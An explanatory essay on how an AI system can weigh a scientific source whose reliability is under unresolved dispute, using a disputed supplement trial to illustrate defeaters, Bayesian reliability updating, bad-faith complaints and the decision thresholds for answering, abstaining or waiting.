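# How AI systems should use evidence from a disputed source before the dispute is resolved

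## What is an unresolved dispute about a source, and what responses are open to an AI system?

An AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks depends on sources such as journal articles, news reports, databases and people's posts. Sometimes it needs a source whose trustworthiness is still being debated. A dispute is unresolved when there is a credible challenge to a source or claim, and no accepted process, such as a journal's investigation or a platform's review, has upheld or dismissed the challenge. The system has to respond in some way in the meantime, and saying nothing also has consequences.

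Suppose a clinical trial reports that a dietary supplement lowers blood pressure. The journal that published the trial later issues an expression of concern, a notice that the paper's reliability is in question but the editors have not reached a final conclusion. A user with mildly raised blood pressure asks a chatbot whether to take the supplement. An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, is drafting a guidance sheet for a clinic and must decide whether to include the trial's result.

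Neither ignoring the notice nor discarding the trial is obviously right. Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017), in *Concern noted*, identified 300 biomedical papers under such notices. By December 2016, journals had retracted a quarter of them, formally withdrawing them as unreliable. A system that ignored every notice would have kept relying on about 75 papers that were later retracted, while one that discarded every paper under a notice would have lost about 225 that were not. Those 225 weren't necessarily sound, since editors had left many of the cases open. Either error can hurt the user, who might swap a prescribed drug for a useless pill or pass up something that works.

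### Challenges to a claim and challenges to its source

People can object to the supplement trial in two different ways. One critic might say that the supplement does not work and point to a larger trial that found no effect. Another might say that the disputed trial's data may be unsound, without having a view on whether the supplement works.

Real source disputes often look like the second case. In *Responses to concerns raised about publications don't address the concerns raised*, Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2023) examined trials from a single research group and found that the data did not show the patterns valid randomisation would produce. Many of the published statistics on patients' starting characteristics also did not match a recalculation. These findings do not directly show whether the treatments helped patients.

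The philosopher John Pollock gave the two kinds of objection their standard names. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock uses the example of an ornithologist called Herbert, who tells you that not all swans are white. If you had concluded that all swans are white from those you have seen, Herbert's testimony rebuts your conclusion. Then Simon, whom you trust, says, "Don't believe Herbert. He is incompetent." Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony because it removes your reason for taking Herbert's word, although it gives you no reason to doubt that Herbert said it or to think that all swans are white.

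McGrath (2021) states Pollock's definition more exactly in *Undercutting Defeat*. If P is the evidence and Q is the conclusion someone draws from it, an undercutter is a reason to doubt or deny that P would be true only if Q were true. In the running example, P is "the trial reported a fall in blood pressure" and Q is "the supplement lowers blood pressure". The undercutter is a reason to doubt that the trial would have reported a fall only if the supplement worked. This is close to a doubt about source reliability, which here means how strongly a source's making a claim depends on the claim being true.

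The definition also explains why an undercutter is not evidence for the opposite conclusion. If somebody invented the trial's data, the paper would have reported a fall whether or not the supplement works, so the report is not evidence either way. Confidence should then depend on the other evidence. If two sound earlier trials found a benefit, the supplement probably still works. If there is no other evidence, little is known about whether it works. It is a mistake to conclude that the supplement is useless because the study was discredited. Someone who already thought most supplements do nothing may well conclude that this one is probably useless, but the reason is that earlier belief, not the notice.

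Pollock also points out that rebutting defeat is symmetrical and undercutting defeat is not. Two trials with opposite results count against each other. In Pollock's parallel example, Jones comes into a windowless room and reports rain, Smith comes in and denies it, and both are reliable. With nothing else to go on, you should withhold belief about the weather. The supplement trial's result, by contrast, does not count against the charge that its data are unsound. Answering that charge requires something else, such as an inspection of the raw data or good grounds for distrusting the critic. If the answer succeeds, the lost support comes back. In the swan case, Simon's remark about Herbert reinstates the generalisation that Herbert's testimony had defeated. This is a good reason to treat any loss of confidence in a disputed source as reversible.

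McGrath notes that one consideration can both rebut and undercut. For example, a reanalysis might show that the researchers had swapped the labels of the two groups, so that the reported fall was really a rise. McGrath also counts a partial loss of support as defeat. This suits an expression of concern better than Pollock's division of conclusions into defeated and undefeated ones, because the notice establishes only that the data might be bad.

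*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated reasoning puzzles for language models, adds undermining, an attack on the premise itself. In the supplement example, this would mean discovering that the trial never reported a fall in blood pressure and the system had misread the abstract. It is worth ruling this out before considering the journal's notice.

### Unverified, disputed, refuted and cleared

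A source's standing can change while its text stays exactly the same. Four statuses cover most of what matters here.

| Status | What has happened | The supplement trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has independently checked the source or credibly challenged it | A new paper that no other team has examined |
| Disputed | Someone has made a credible challenge, and no accepted process has ruled on it | The journal has published its notice and the inquiry continues |
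| Refuted | An accepted process has upheld the challenge | The journal retracts the paper because the data are unreliable |
| Cleared | An accepted process has dismissed the challenge | The journal examines the raw data and finds nothing wrong |

Much of what a system reads is merely unverified, and treating all of it as disputed would put a large share of its reading under suspicion. A source should count as disputed only when the challenge to it is credible. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, sets a usable threshold in its guidance. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should issue an expression of concern when the concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but the information does not yet settle whether a correction or retraction is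 due. A documented mismatch in the supplement trial's figures might meet that standard, but one angry post about the trial would not.

However, a dispute can exist without an official notice. Bolland and colleagues sent their findings to the journals that published the trials. The journals addressed none of the findings and planned no action on most, so readers of the trials have no way of knowing about the dispute. A system that looks only for official notices would wrongly class these disputed trials as unverified.

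"Refuted" and "cleared" also need to be used carefully, because they can apply to a source without applying to its claim. Retracting the supplement trial removes a reason to believe the supplement works, but it doesn't show that the supplement fails. If the trial is cleared, it can again be weighed like any other single study, which may still be small or wrong.

Some disputes never reach either outcome. According to Retraction Watch, COPE's guidance allows for concerns that nobody can resolve and lets an expression of concern stand permanently. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives the example of data that were available at publication but no longer are.

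Disputes that do get resolved can still take years. Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 clinical papers that they considered potentially untrustworthy, and reported the results in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025). By April 2024 the journals had decided 263 cases and left 628 pending. The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months, and only 13% of papers got one within the first year. Of the decided cases, 152 ended in retraction, 30 in no action, and 75 in an expression of concern, which means the journal closed the case while still having doubts about the paper. Specialists had picked out these papers as suspicious, so the high share of bad outcomes can't be applied to every paper that somebody complains about.

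A notice can also disappear without the journal having cleared the paper. Vaught and colleagues found nine notices that were no longer available on the journals' websites, and in five of those cases the journal had later retracted the paper. Publishers had formally withdrawn only six of the 221 original notices in the study. Waiting until a dispute is settled may therefore mean waiting indefinitely, so a system needs an interim approach that it can keep using for years.

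### Downweighting, abstaining and flagging

Provisional downweighting means giving a disputed source less influence for now, in a way the system can reverse. A chatbot that does only this might tell the user, "The supplement may lower blood pressure a little, but the evidence is weak."

Abstention means declining to answer or act, either entirely or only on the disputed point. A chatbot might reply, "I can't say at present whether this supplement lowers blood pressure." If it abstains only on that point, it can still explain the supplement's known interactions with other drugs or how to measure blood pressure at home.

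Flagging means using or reporting the source while saying that it is disputed, as in "One trial found that the supplement lowers blood pressure, but its journal has since warned that the trial may be unreliable."

Downweighting concerns what the system believes, meaning only the confidence that governs its answers. Abstention concerns what it does, and flagging concerns what it says. A system can therefore adopt any of them without the others, but each has a shortcoming when used alone. After the downweighted reply, the user cannot tell whether the evidence is weak because the trial was small or because its data are in doubt. The abstaining reply gives the user nothing to raise with a doctor. A system that flags the dispute can still give the trial full weight. For example, the agent could put the supplement at the top of the clinic's sheet with the warning in a footnote.

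A scoring rule proposed for AI research systems makes that last gap easy to see. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests grading a system's output as

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim),

with the divisor never less than 1. An answer with four supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper that carries no warning, scores 0.75. Add the warning and the score rises to 1, even if the conclusion rests on the retracted paper as heavily as before. The rule rightly spares neutral discussion of a retraction, and it is a reasonable test of flagging. It does not measure downweighting.

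These responses can be combined. The agent could keep the supplement out of the clinic's recommendations, tell the staff that it has done so because of the journal's notice, and store the finding at reduced weight with a link to the notice so that it can restore the finding later. The chatbot can do much the same in one sentence: "I wouldn't rely on it for now, because the journal behind the main trial has questioned the trial's reliability." How far to lower the finding's weight depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and whether to hold back depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

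### Where a language model meets a disputed source

These responses are possible only if the system can find out about the dispute. A language model encounters sources in two ways. The first is training, in which developers adjust the model's internal parameters on a very large body of text. The model can then reproduce much of what the text contained, but its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again. The second is retrieval, in which software fetches pages when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) note in *Whose Facts Win?* that developers use retrieval to reduce invented facts, but that it creates a new problem when the fetched texts contradict one another.

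A dispute can be missing from the training data. If the journal published its notice after the developers collected their text, the data may include the trial but will not include the notice. Older corrections can also be missing. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that a public collection of scientific papers used for training contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

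In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether three downloadable models, working offline, could identify 161 high-profile retracted papers as retracted from their titles and abstracts. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted, although every retraction came well before their training data ended. The stated reason was often that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, but they usually wouldn't, because journals tend to record retractions outside the paper's own text. Expressions of concern are less final than retractions and less widely reported, so models probably retain even less information about them, though Thelwall did not test that.

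Retrieval can supply information about a source's status that a model did not learn in training. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU law, one as first published and one as officially corrected. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. This task was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer, whereas an expression of concern does not settle whether a source is reliable. Still, the larger models could clearly use information about a text's status once they had it.

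A model's training data may also include news coverage of a dispute that the retrieved source doesn't mention, because the source is a press release or a copy of the paper saved before the notice appeared. Or the training data may include a dispute that the journal has since closed.

Retrieval has another advantage, which a disagreement among philosophers helps show. Scott Sturgeon, whom McGrath discusses, argues against Pollock that doubts about a source undercut your belief only if you think the belief rests on that source. In McGrath's version of the example, a milk taster believes she judges by taste but actually judges by smell. When she is told that her sense of smell is unreliable, she sees no reason to change her mind about the milk. McGrath replies that when someone infers a conclusion from evidence, Pollock's account holds even if they have no belief about where the conclusion came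 from.

Whoever is right about justification, a language model can easily end up in the taster's position. It may have learned "this supplement lowers blood pressure" from the trial, a press release and dozens of web pages that repeat them, usually with no record of which text made it confident in the claim. A notice about the trial is then little help in deciding how far to lower that confidence. A retrieved paper, by contrast, appears in the input with its title and date, so a notice can be matched to it.

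When an AI system's memory disagrees with the pages it retrieves, it should not automatically prefer either. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a system for medical questions, notes that the retrieved evidence may be newer, but may also be irrelevant or unreliable. The system lets that evidence overturn an established answer only if it directly addresses the point of disagreement and comes from credible, relevant sources. A notice from the trial's own journal is credible enough, but it is an undercutter and gives no rival answer about blood pressure. A system that detects conflicts only by comparing answers could therefore read the notice and find no conflict.

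## How much should an unresolved dispute lower confidence in a source?

An expression of concern lowers confidence in the trial and therefore in the supplement. Elementary probability is enough to calculate both effects. The worked example uses hypothetical numbers.

### The supplement trial in numbers

Suppose a system puts the probability that the supplement works at 0.30 before reading the trial, and the trial is reliable with probability r. A reliable trial can still be wrong by chance, so it has a 0.9 chance of reporting a benefit if the supplement works and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. An unreliable trial has a 0.5 chance of reporting a benefit either way, so its report carries no information about whether the supplement works.

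Take r = 0.8. If the supplement works, the chance of a positive report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, then gives

belief = (0.30 × 0.82) ÷ (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18) = 0.66.

Other values of r give other results:

| Probability r that the trial is reliable | Belief that the supplement works, after the report |
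|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

However low r goes, belief never drops below the 0.30 it started from, as one would expect with an undercutter.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built this model to study what scientists can learn from instruments they do not fully trust. In their version, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, such as a larger fall in blood pressure among the patients who took the supplement. The consequence holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and q if it is false. A reliable instrument always reports correctly whether the consequence holds. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts. If h is the prior probability of the hypothesis, then after a positive report

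belief = h(rp + (1 − r)a) ÷ [h(rp + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(rq + (1 − r)a)].

The supplement example sets h = 0.30, p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and a = 0.5. Economists have used the same idea. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that in Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model of media bias, people don't know whether a news source is of high or low quality, and they apply Bayes' rule to what it reports.

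Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, counts the assumption that an unreliable trial's result is a coin toss among the model's limitations. People who invent trial data probably prefer to invent a benefit. If an unreliable trial reports a benefit 80% of the time, then at r = 0.5 a report of benefit raises belief to 0.45 instead of 0.50.

A source can also be worse than random, for example if researchers swap the labels of the two groups, and belief should then drop below 0.30. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson, in which sources can range from always wrong to always right. When the only information in a notice is that the data may be unsound, it seems safer to treat a bad trial as uninformative than as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

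### Treating the notice as evidence about the trial

Suppose 800 of every 1,000 trials like this one are reliable, and critics dispute 10% of the reliable trials and 40% of the unreliable ones. That makes 80 disputed trials of each kind, so a disputed trial is as likely to be reliable as not. When the system learns of the dispute, it should lower r, the probability that the trial is reliable, from 0.8 to 0.5, and its belief that the supplement works from 0.66 to 0.50.

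Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If critics disputed 1% of reliable trials and 4% of unreliable ones, r would still fall to 0.5. A system can therefore update r without knowing how common disputes are, as long as it knows how many times more often critics dispute unreliable sources than reliable ones.

That ratio is hard to measure directly, but records of how disputes ended suggest what r should be afterwards. Journals had retracted a quarter of the papers that Vaught and colleagues found under expressions of concern. If all the others were sound, which is optimistic, r would be 0.75 for a paper under such a notice. In the sample collected by Shivantha and colleagues, only 36 of the 263 cases that journals had decided ended in a correction or no action, which would put r at about 0.14. In the supplement example, these values of r give beliefs of 0.63 and 0.35.

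One likely reason for the gap is that the challenges differed so much in quality. Shivantha and colleagues' team eventually used a checklist covering matters such as drop-out rates and patients' starting characteristics. It wrote to a journal only if a paper raised concerns in several areas or contained one finding that strongly suggested bad data. By contrast, 41 of the 300 papers in Vaught and colleagues' study were covered by a single notice that a publisher had issued for everything a journal published in a six-month period. Such a blanket notice gives much less reason to doubt any particular paper.

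A system should also read the stated reason for a notice before deciding how far to lower r. In *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026) found 97 expressions of concern that mentioned a conflict of interest, and in 52 of them it was the only reason given. An undisclosed payment from the supplement's maker is a reason to suspect bias, but it isn't evidence of a particular fault in the data.

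The calculation also assumes that critics are reacting to the trial's quality, not its conclusion. Some critics might challenge the trial only because they think a supplement is unlikely to lower blood pressure. The prior of 0.30 already accounts for that, so lowering r for the same reason would count it twice.

### Why belief settles at 0.50

If the trial proves reliable, belief should rise to 0.79, and if it proves unreliable, belief should return to 0.30. With r at 0.5, the current belief is 0.50 rather than the midpoint of about 0.55, because the report itself is evidence against the trial's reliability.

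A reliable trial would report a benefit only 34% of the time (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1), since the supplement probably doesn't work. An unreliable trial would do so 50% of the time. A positive report is therefore slight evidence that the trial is unreliable, which lowers r from 0.5 to about 0.40. The probability that the supplement works, averaged over both cases, is then 0.40 × 0.79 + 0.60 × 0.30, or about 0.50.

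So the figure of 0.50 already accounts for the chance that the journal will retract the paper. Lowering it further because the inquiry is still open would count the same dispute against the trial twice.

People seem to revise their view of a source according to how expected its claim is. Participants did this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), after reading short scenarios in which, for example, a nurse recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also support Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their estimates of a source's reliability.

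This can be reasonable and still entrench mistakes, because a system with a badly mistaken prior will come to trust the sources that share the mistake. If the system's prior for the supplement had been 0.70, the same report would have raised r from 0.5 to 0.57.

### Disputes made in bad faith

If unresolved disputes lower a source's weight, people have a reason to manufacture them. Suppose a rival company files complaints against 40% of supplement trials, regardless of quality. Of the 1,000 trials, it disputes 320 reliable ones and 80 unreliable ones. Reliable trials still make up 80% of those disputed, so r should stay at 0.8 and belief at 0.66.

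*How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) models the same inference in more detail. In its simulations, observers watch an authority debunk claims and infer why it did so. The authority may care about accuracy, or it may gain from harming whoever made the claim. When observers are confident that it is impartial and cares about accuracy, they learn a lot from its debunking about whether the claim is true. They learn little if they think it is biased, because a biased authority would have debunked the claim even if it were true.

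This makes it hard to discredit a source through the number of complaints alone. A hundred complaints that the company would have filed against any trial count for no more than one. To lower r, the company has to produce something that critics can rarely produce against a sound trial, such as published statistics that do not match a recalculation. Such a charge is harder to fake because anyone can check it.

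But many empty complaints can still do damage by hiding the genuine ones. Suppose the honest critics carry on as before while the company files complaints against half of all trials at random. Then 55% of reliable trials and 70% of unreliable ones are disputed. A system that records only whether a trial is disputed should lower r only to 0.76 and belief to 0.64. The people behind a fraudulent trial would benefit, because an honest challenge to it would barely lower the system's confidence. To avoid this, a system needs to record who made each challenge and on what grounds.

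An AI system also has to judge critics by something other than whether it likes their conclusions. Radkani and colleagues ran 243 pairs of simulations in which two groups began with opposite views of a topic but the same view of the authority. The groups came to agree in only a minority of these pairs. When both groups were sure of their views on the topic and unsure about the authority, the authority's debunking did not lead them to agree. An AI system that assumed every unwelcome critic was acting in bad faith would be just as hard to correct. A critic's record in past disputes is a better guide, as is any part of the charge that the system can check for itself.

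Adjusting for a critic's motives doesn't correct for a critic who reports real flaws selectively. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model how the tobacco industry promoted genuine independent studies that happened to suit it. In the model, this can mislead policy makers even when they update rationally on all the evidence they have. Disputes could mislead in the same way if a company reported only real flaws, and only in trials that hurt its sales. Each complaint would deserve consideration, but equally flawed trials that helped the company would remain undisputed. The best protection is to look for flaws in the favourable trials as well.

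A wrong reliability signal can be worse than none. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared a memory system for AI agents that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule with a method that keeps the latest statement. When every source had the same reliability rating, the Bayesian system scored 67.1 and the simpler method scored 73.5. When the ratings matched how much trust each source deserved, the Bayesian system scored 100 and the simpler method scored 74.3. When the test made the confident statements wrong, every method that relied on confidence failed.

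### Copies, repeat trials and independent sources

Suppose the system finds a second report that the supplement works. How much this should add depends on where the report came from.

A press release about the same trial adds nothing, so belief stays at 0.50. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calls each distinct underlying observation an evidence root. Under its rule, belief depends on which roots the reports trace back to, not on how many reports there are. A hundred web pages about the supplement trial share one root. News stories about the journal's notice should likewise count as one dispute, however many there are.

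If the second report comes from a separate trial by an unconnected team, and that trial also has r = 0.5, belief rises to 0.70. At r = 0.5, a positive report has a probability of 0.70 if the supplement works and 0.30 if it doesn't, so each report multiplies the odds by 7/3. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so the first report makes them even and the second makes them 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.70. This requires the sources to be independent, which *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* explains to mean that what one source reports doesn't affect what another reports.

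A new trial by the original team falls in between. It has new patients, but if the team is careless or dishonest, both trials are probably unreliable. If the two trials are either both reliable or both unreliable, belief comes to 0.64.

Bovens and Hartmann found that another positive report from the same source can lower confidence. This happens when the source was already doubtful, would probably give positive reports if it were unreliable, and is testing for something that would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true. For example, a laboratory that finds a benefit in every supplement it tests may look less trustworthy with each positive result.

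They also found that repeating a measurement on one instrument is sometimes better than using a second instrument. If a faulty instrument would seldom give a positive result, two positives in a row from the same instrument are good evidence that it is working. If a faulty instrument's results are instead like the coin toss in the supplement example, a second, independent instrument is always better.

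Real sources are often partly dependent, for instance because two teams share a supplier or a statistician. Claveau also criticises Bovens and Hartmann for leaving such intermediate cases out of their comparison. People can also disagree about how independent sources are. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports experiments in which people received the same conflicting testimony from two groups of sources. Their beliefs could move further apart if they disagreed about which group's members were more independent.

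A system that stores trust scores might save a belief of 0.50 and an r of 0.40 after the first report, then use both as fresh starting points when the same team publishes again. It would arrive at 0.66 instead of the correct 0.64. Merdes and colleagues explain that after a report, the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent, because a sound trial is now more likely if the supplement works. Treating them as independent gives later reports the wrong weight and makes the result depend on the order in which they arrive.

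The remedy is to keep the original values and the full list of reports and disputes, and recompute from the beginning each time. Merdes and colleagues think this is unrealistic for real-world agents. It should be easier for software with a database, at least for a modest number of sources. This method also makes the downweighting easy to reverse.

### Moving weight to "unknown"

The statistician Glenn Shafer proposed a different way to allow for doubtful sources. In his theory, support for a claim and support for its opposite need not add up to 1, because some of the weight can stay uncommitted. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) sets out the rule. You multiply the weight a source gives to each specific conclusion by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then add the weight you removed to "unknown".

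Suppose the supplement trial, taken at face value, supports assigning a weight of 0.9 to "it works" and leaving 0.1 uncommitted. A reliability factor of 0.5 reduces the weight on "it works" to 0.45 and raises the uncommitted weight to 0.55. "It doesn't work" still gets no weight, as it should, because an undercutter isn't evidence that the supplement fails. The rule also distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, whereas a Bayesian belief of 0.50 could mean either.

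*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) objects to this method because a small discount can change the result enormously. In a version of its example with round numbers, one reviewer of the trial's odd data puts 99% on a copying error and 1% on chance, while another puts 99% on fraud and 1% on chance. Shafer's theory combines these judgments with Dempster's rule, which discards incompatible pairs of conclusions and rescales what is left. Chance gets all the weight because it is the only explanation both reviewers allow. If you first discount each reviewer by 1%, copying error and fraud get about 49% each and chance gets about 1.5%.

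The paper also objects that the rule sets a source's reliability without considering what the source reported. People ordinarily trust a source less after it makes an implausible report, as when r fell from 0.5 to 0.40 in the supplement example. Merdes and colleagues note a similar limit in Jeffrey conditionalization, another standard way of handling uncertain evidence, which takes the degree of uncertainty as given and provides no way to revise it.

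The Bayesian model is more useful for a disputed trial because it shows how a dispute should change r. Shafer's "unknown" is still worth reporting to a user, who may want to know how much of the system's uncertainty comes from a lack of usable evidence.

### When nobody can give r a number

A fair objection is that nobody knows the probability that a particular trial is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes made a general version of this objection in 1921, arguing that practical judgement cannot attach a number to the probability of every argument.

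Judging a source by what it says doesn't reliably show how much to trust it. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports about one claim from a single source. Some agents raised their trust when a report fitted their current beliefs and lowered it when it didn't. Others kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. When the agents started with no useful information about the claim, the two kinds were almost equally accurate, and neither could recognise a source that was consistently wrong. In earlier simulations, reported in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) also found conditions in which no strategy helps.

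The information has to come from other cases, in which somebody later found out whether a source was right. Some exists for clinical trials, but the figures vary widely. Shivantha and colleagues cite one study in which 14% of more than 500 trials submitted to a journal contained false data, and a guideline that excluded 45% of eligible trials for failing its trustworthiness criteria. They estimate that at least 25% of the trials behind clinical practice are untrustworthy. A starting value of 0.8 for r is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little generous, and anything between 0.55 and 0.86 would be defensible.

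A system can work with the whole range of values for r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an approach that represents a state of belief as a set of probability functions, each updated by the ordinary rule. For the supplement, values of r between 0.55 and 0.86 before the notice give beliefs between 0.52 and 0.70. After the notice, the values of r suggested by past disputes, 0.14 to 0.75, give beliefs between 0.35 and 0.63. The notice has lowered confidence even though nobody has settled on a value for r.

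But the range must not be too wide. If the system claims to know nothing about r and allows every value between 0 and 1, its belief in the supplement lies somewhere between 0.30 and 0.79. The notice lowers each value of r, but the lowered values still fill the whole interval, so the range of belief doesn't change. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses it as a problem for the view that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. An AI system can avoid it by taking its limits for r from past cases, as in the supplement example.

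Using a range also shows whether a more exact number is worth working out. If the clinic recommends only treatments that are at least 90% likely to work, the agent can leave out the supplement whether its chance of working is 35% or 63%.

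## When should an AI system wait or decline instead of acting?

A threshold such as the clinic's 90% should reflect both the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from giving no answer. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the simplest rule for weighing the two.

### Chow's rule for answering

Suppose a system loses 1 point for a wrong answer, c points for abstaining, and nothing for a right answer. If it is right with probability p, it expects to lose 1 − p points by answering, so it should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.4, that threshold is 0.6. The chatbot should then say that the supplement works before the journal's notice, when its belief that the supplement works is 0.66, and abstain after the notice lowers that belief to 0.50.

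A yes-or-no question needs a second threshold, because "no" is also an answer. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system should say yes when its belief is above 1 − c, say no when it is below c, and abstain in between. With c at 0.4, the chatbot abstains between 0.4 and 0.6. If the journal retracted the trial and the chatbot's belief returned to 0.30, it would move from abstaining to "probably not". That answer would rest on its initial scepticism about supplements, not on the retraction.

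When c is 0.4, the range of beliefs from 0.35 to 0.63 includes both thresholds, so a more exact estimate would be worth having. When c is 0.2, the chatbot would abstain at every belief in that range.

The rule in this form gives both kinds of error the same penalty. But telling a patient that a useless supplement works may be twice as bad as telling them that a working one doesn't. If the penalty for the first error is 2 and c stays at 0.4, the confidence needed to say "yes" rises to 0.8, so a belief of 0.66 is no longer enough. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, accounts for severity in its scoring. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k and an abstention scores 0, so a system should answer only when its confidence is at least k ÷ (k + 1). When k is 4, that threshold is 80%.

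*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which never happens in practice. A chatbot that reports a 0.66 probability of being right but is right only half the time will answer questions it should have declined.

### What waiting is worth

The agent drafting the clinic's guidance sheet can also hold the sheet back until more information is available. Decision theorists judge that option by the value of information, which is how much the information would improve the result of the final decision, on average. *Value of Information* (2026) credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

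In this example, including the finding scores 10 if it is true and -10 if it is false, leaving it out scores 0, and a delay subtracts 1. We assume for now that resolving the dispute reveals whether the supplement works.

| Option | Belief 0.66 | Belief 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the finding now | 3.2 | 0 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with resolution certain | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wait, with a 10% chance of resolution | 2.5 | −0.5 |

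If the finding has a 0.66 probability of being true, including it now is worth 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 10 = 3.2. If the dispute is certain to be resolved, waiting is worth 6.6 − 1 = 5.6, because the agent will include the finding only if it proves true but loses 1 to the delay. If the chance of resolution is 10%, the agent will probably face the same choice again after waiting, so waiting is worth 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 − 1, or about 2.5, and acting now is better. If the finding's probability is 0.50 and the chance of resolution is still 10%, acting only breaks even and waiting loses, so the agent can do no better than leave the finding out.

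Economists have studied the same problem for firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes McCardle's model, in which the firm adopts above an upper threshold, rejects below a lower one and gathers information in between. If the dispute is certain to be resolved, the guidance sheet's thresholds are beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1. As resolution becomes less likely, the thresholds move closer together, and they meet at 0.5 when the chance of resolution is 20%. Below 20%, waiting is not the best choice at any level of belief.

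Shivantha and colleagues' sample suggests that journals often fall short of that, since only 13% of the papers were decided within a year. Bočina and colleagues found that 22.7% of expressions of concern about conflicts of interest led to a retraction, but they could not tell what happened to the rest. If the cost of 1 covers a year's delay, the agent shouldn't delay the whole sheet until the journal decides.

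The journal's verdict is also worth less than the table shows, because it concerns the trial and not the supplement. For an agent whose belief is 0.50, there is a 40% chance that the trial is reliable. If the journal clears the trial, the agent's belief rises only to 0.79, and including the finding is then worth a little under 6. Waiting for a certain verdict is therefore worth about 1.4 after subtracting the loss from delay, not 4.0.

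### Mistakes that are severe or hard to undo

If a wrong entry on the sheet led some patients to stop taking a prescribed drug, the loss might be 30 instead of 10. The agent should then include the finding only if its belief is above 0.75. At 0.66, including it would lose 3.6 on average. If the dispute were certain to be resolved, waiting would still be worth 5.6, because the agent would never include a false finding. If the chance of resolution were 10%, the agent should leave the finding out.

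Waiting is more attractive when mistakes are irreversible. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The same reasoning favours acting when mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose staff can withdraw the sheet so quickly that a wrong entry loses only 2 once the finding is shown to be wrong. If the dispute is certain to be resolved, including the finding immediately is worth 5.9 at belief 0.66, compared with 5.6 for waiting. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient has a stroke that an effective treatment would have prevented.

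It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly undoing an AI agent's action: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A draft in the clinic's private folder can meet all three. Once the clinic emails the sheet to patients, restoring a backup can't undo what they have read. Even a private draft needs care, because in the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since.

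*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes different standards of evidence for reversible and irreversible actions. A repair robot may take a reversible step unless it knows that a precondition is false, but it may take an irreversible step only after verifying every precondition. Reaching for a spare part in its recorded location wastes a few seconds if the slot is empty, whereas removing a module from a powered unit can permanently damage the hardware.

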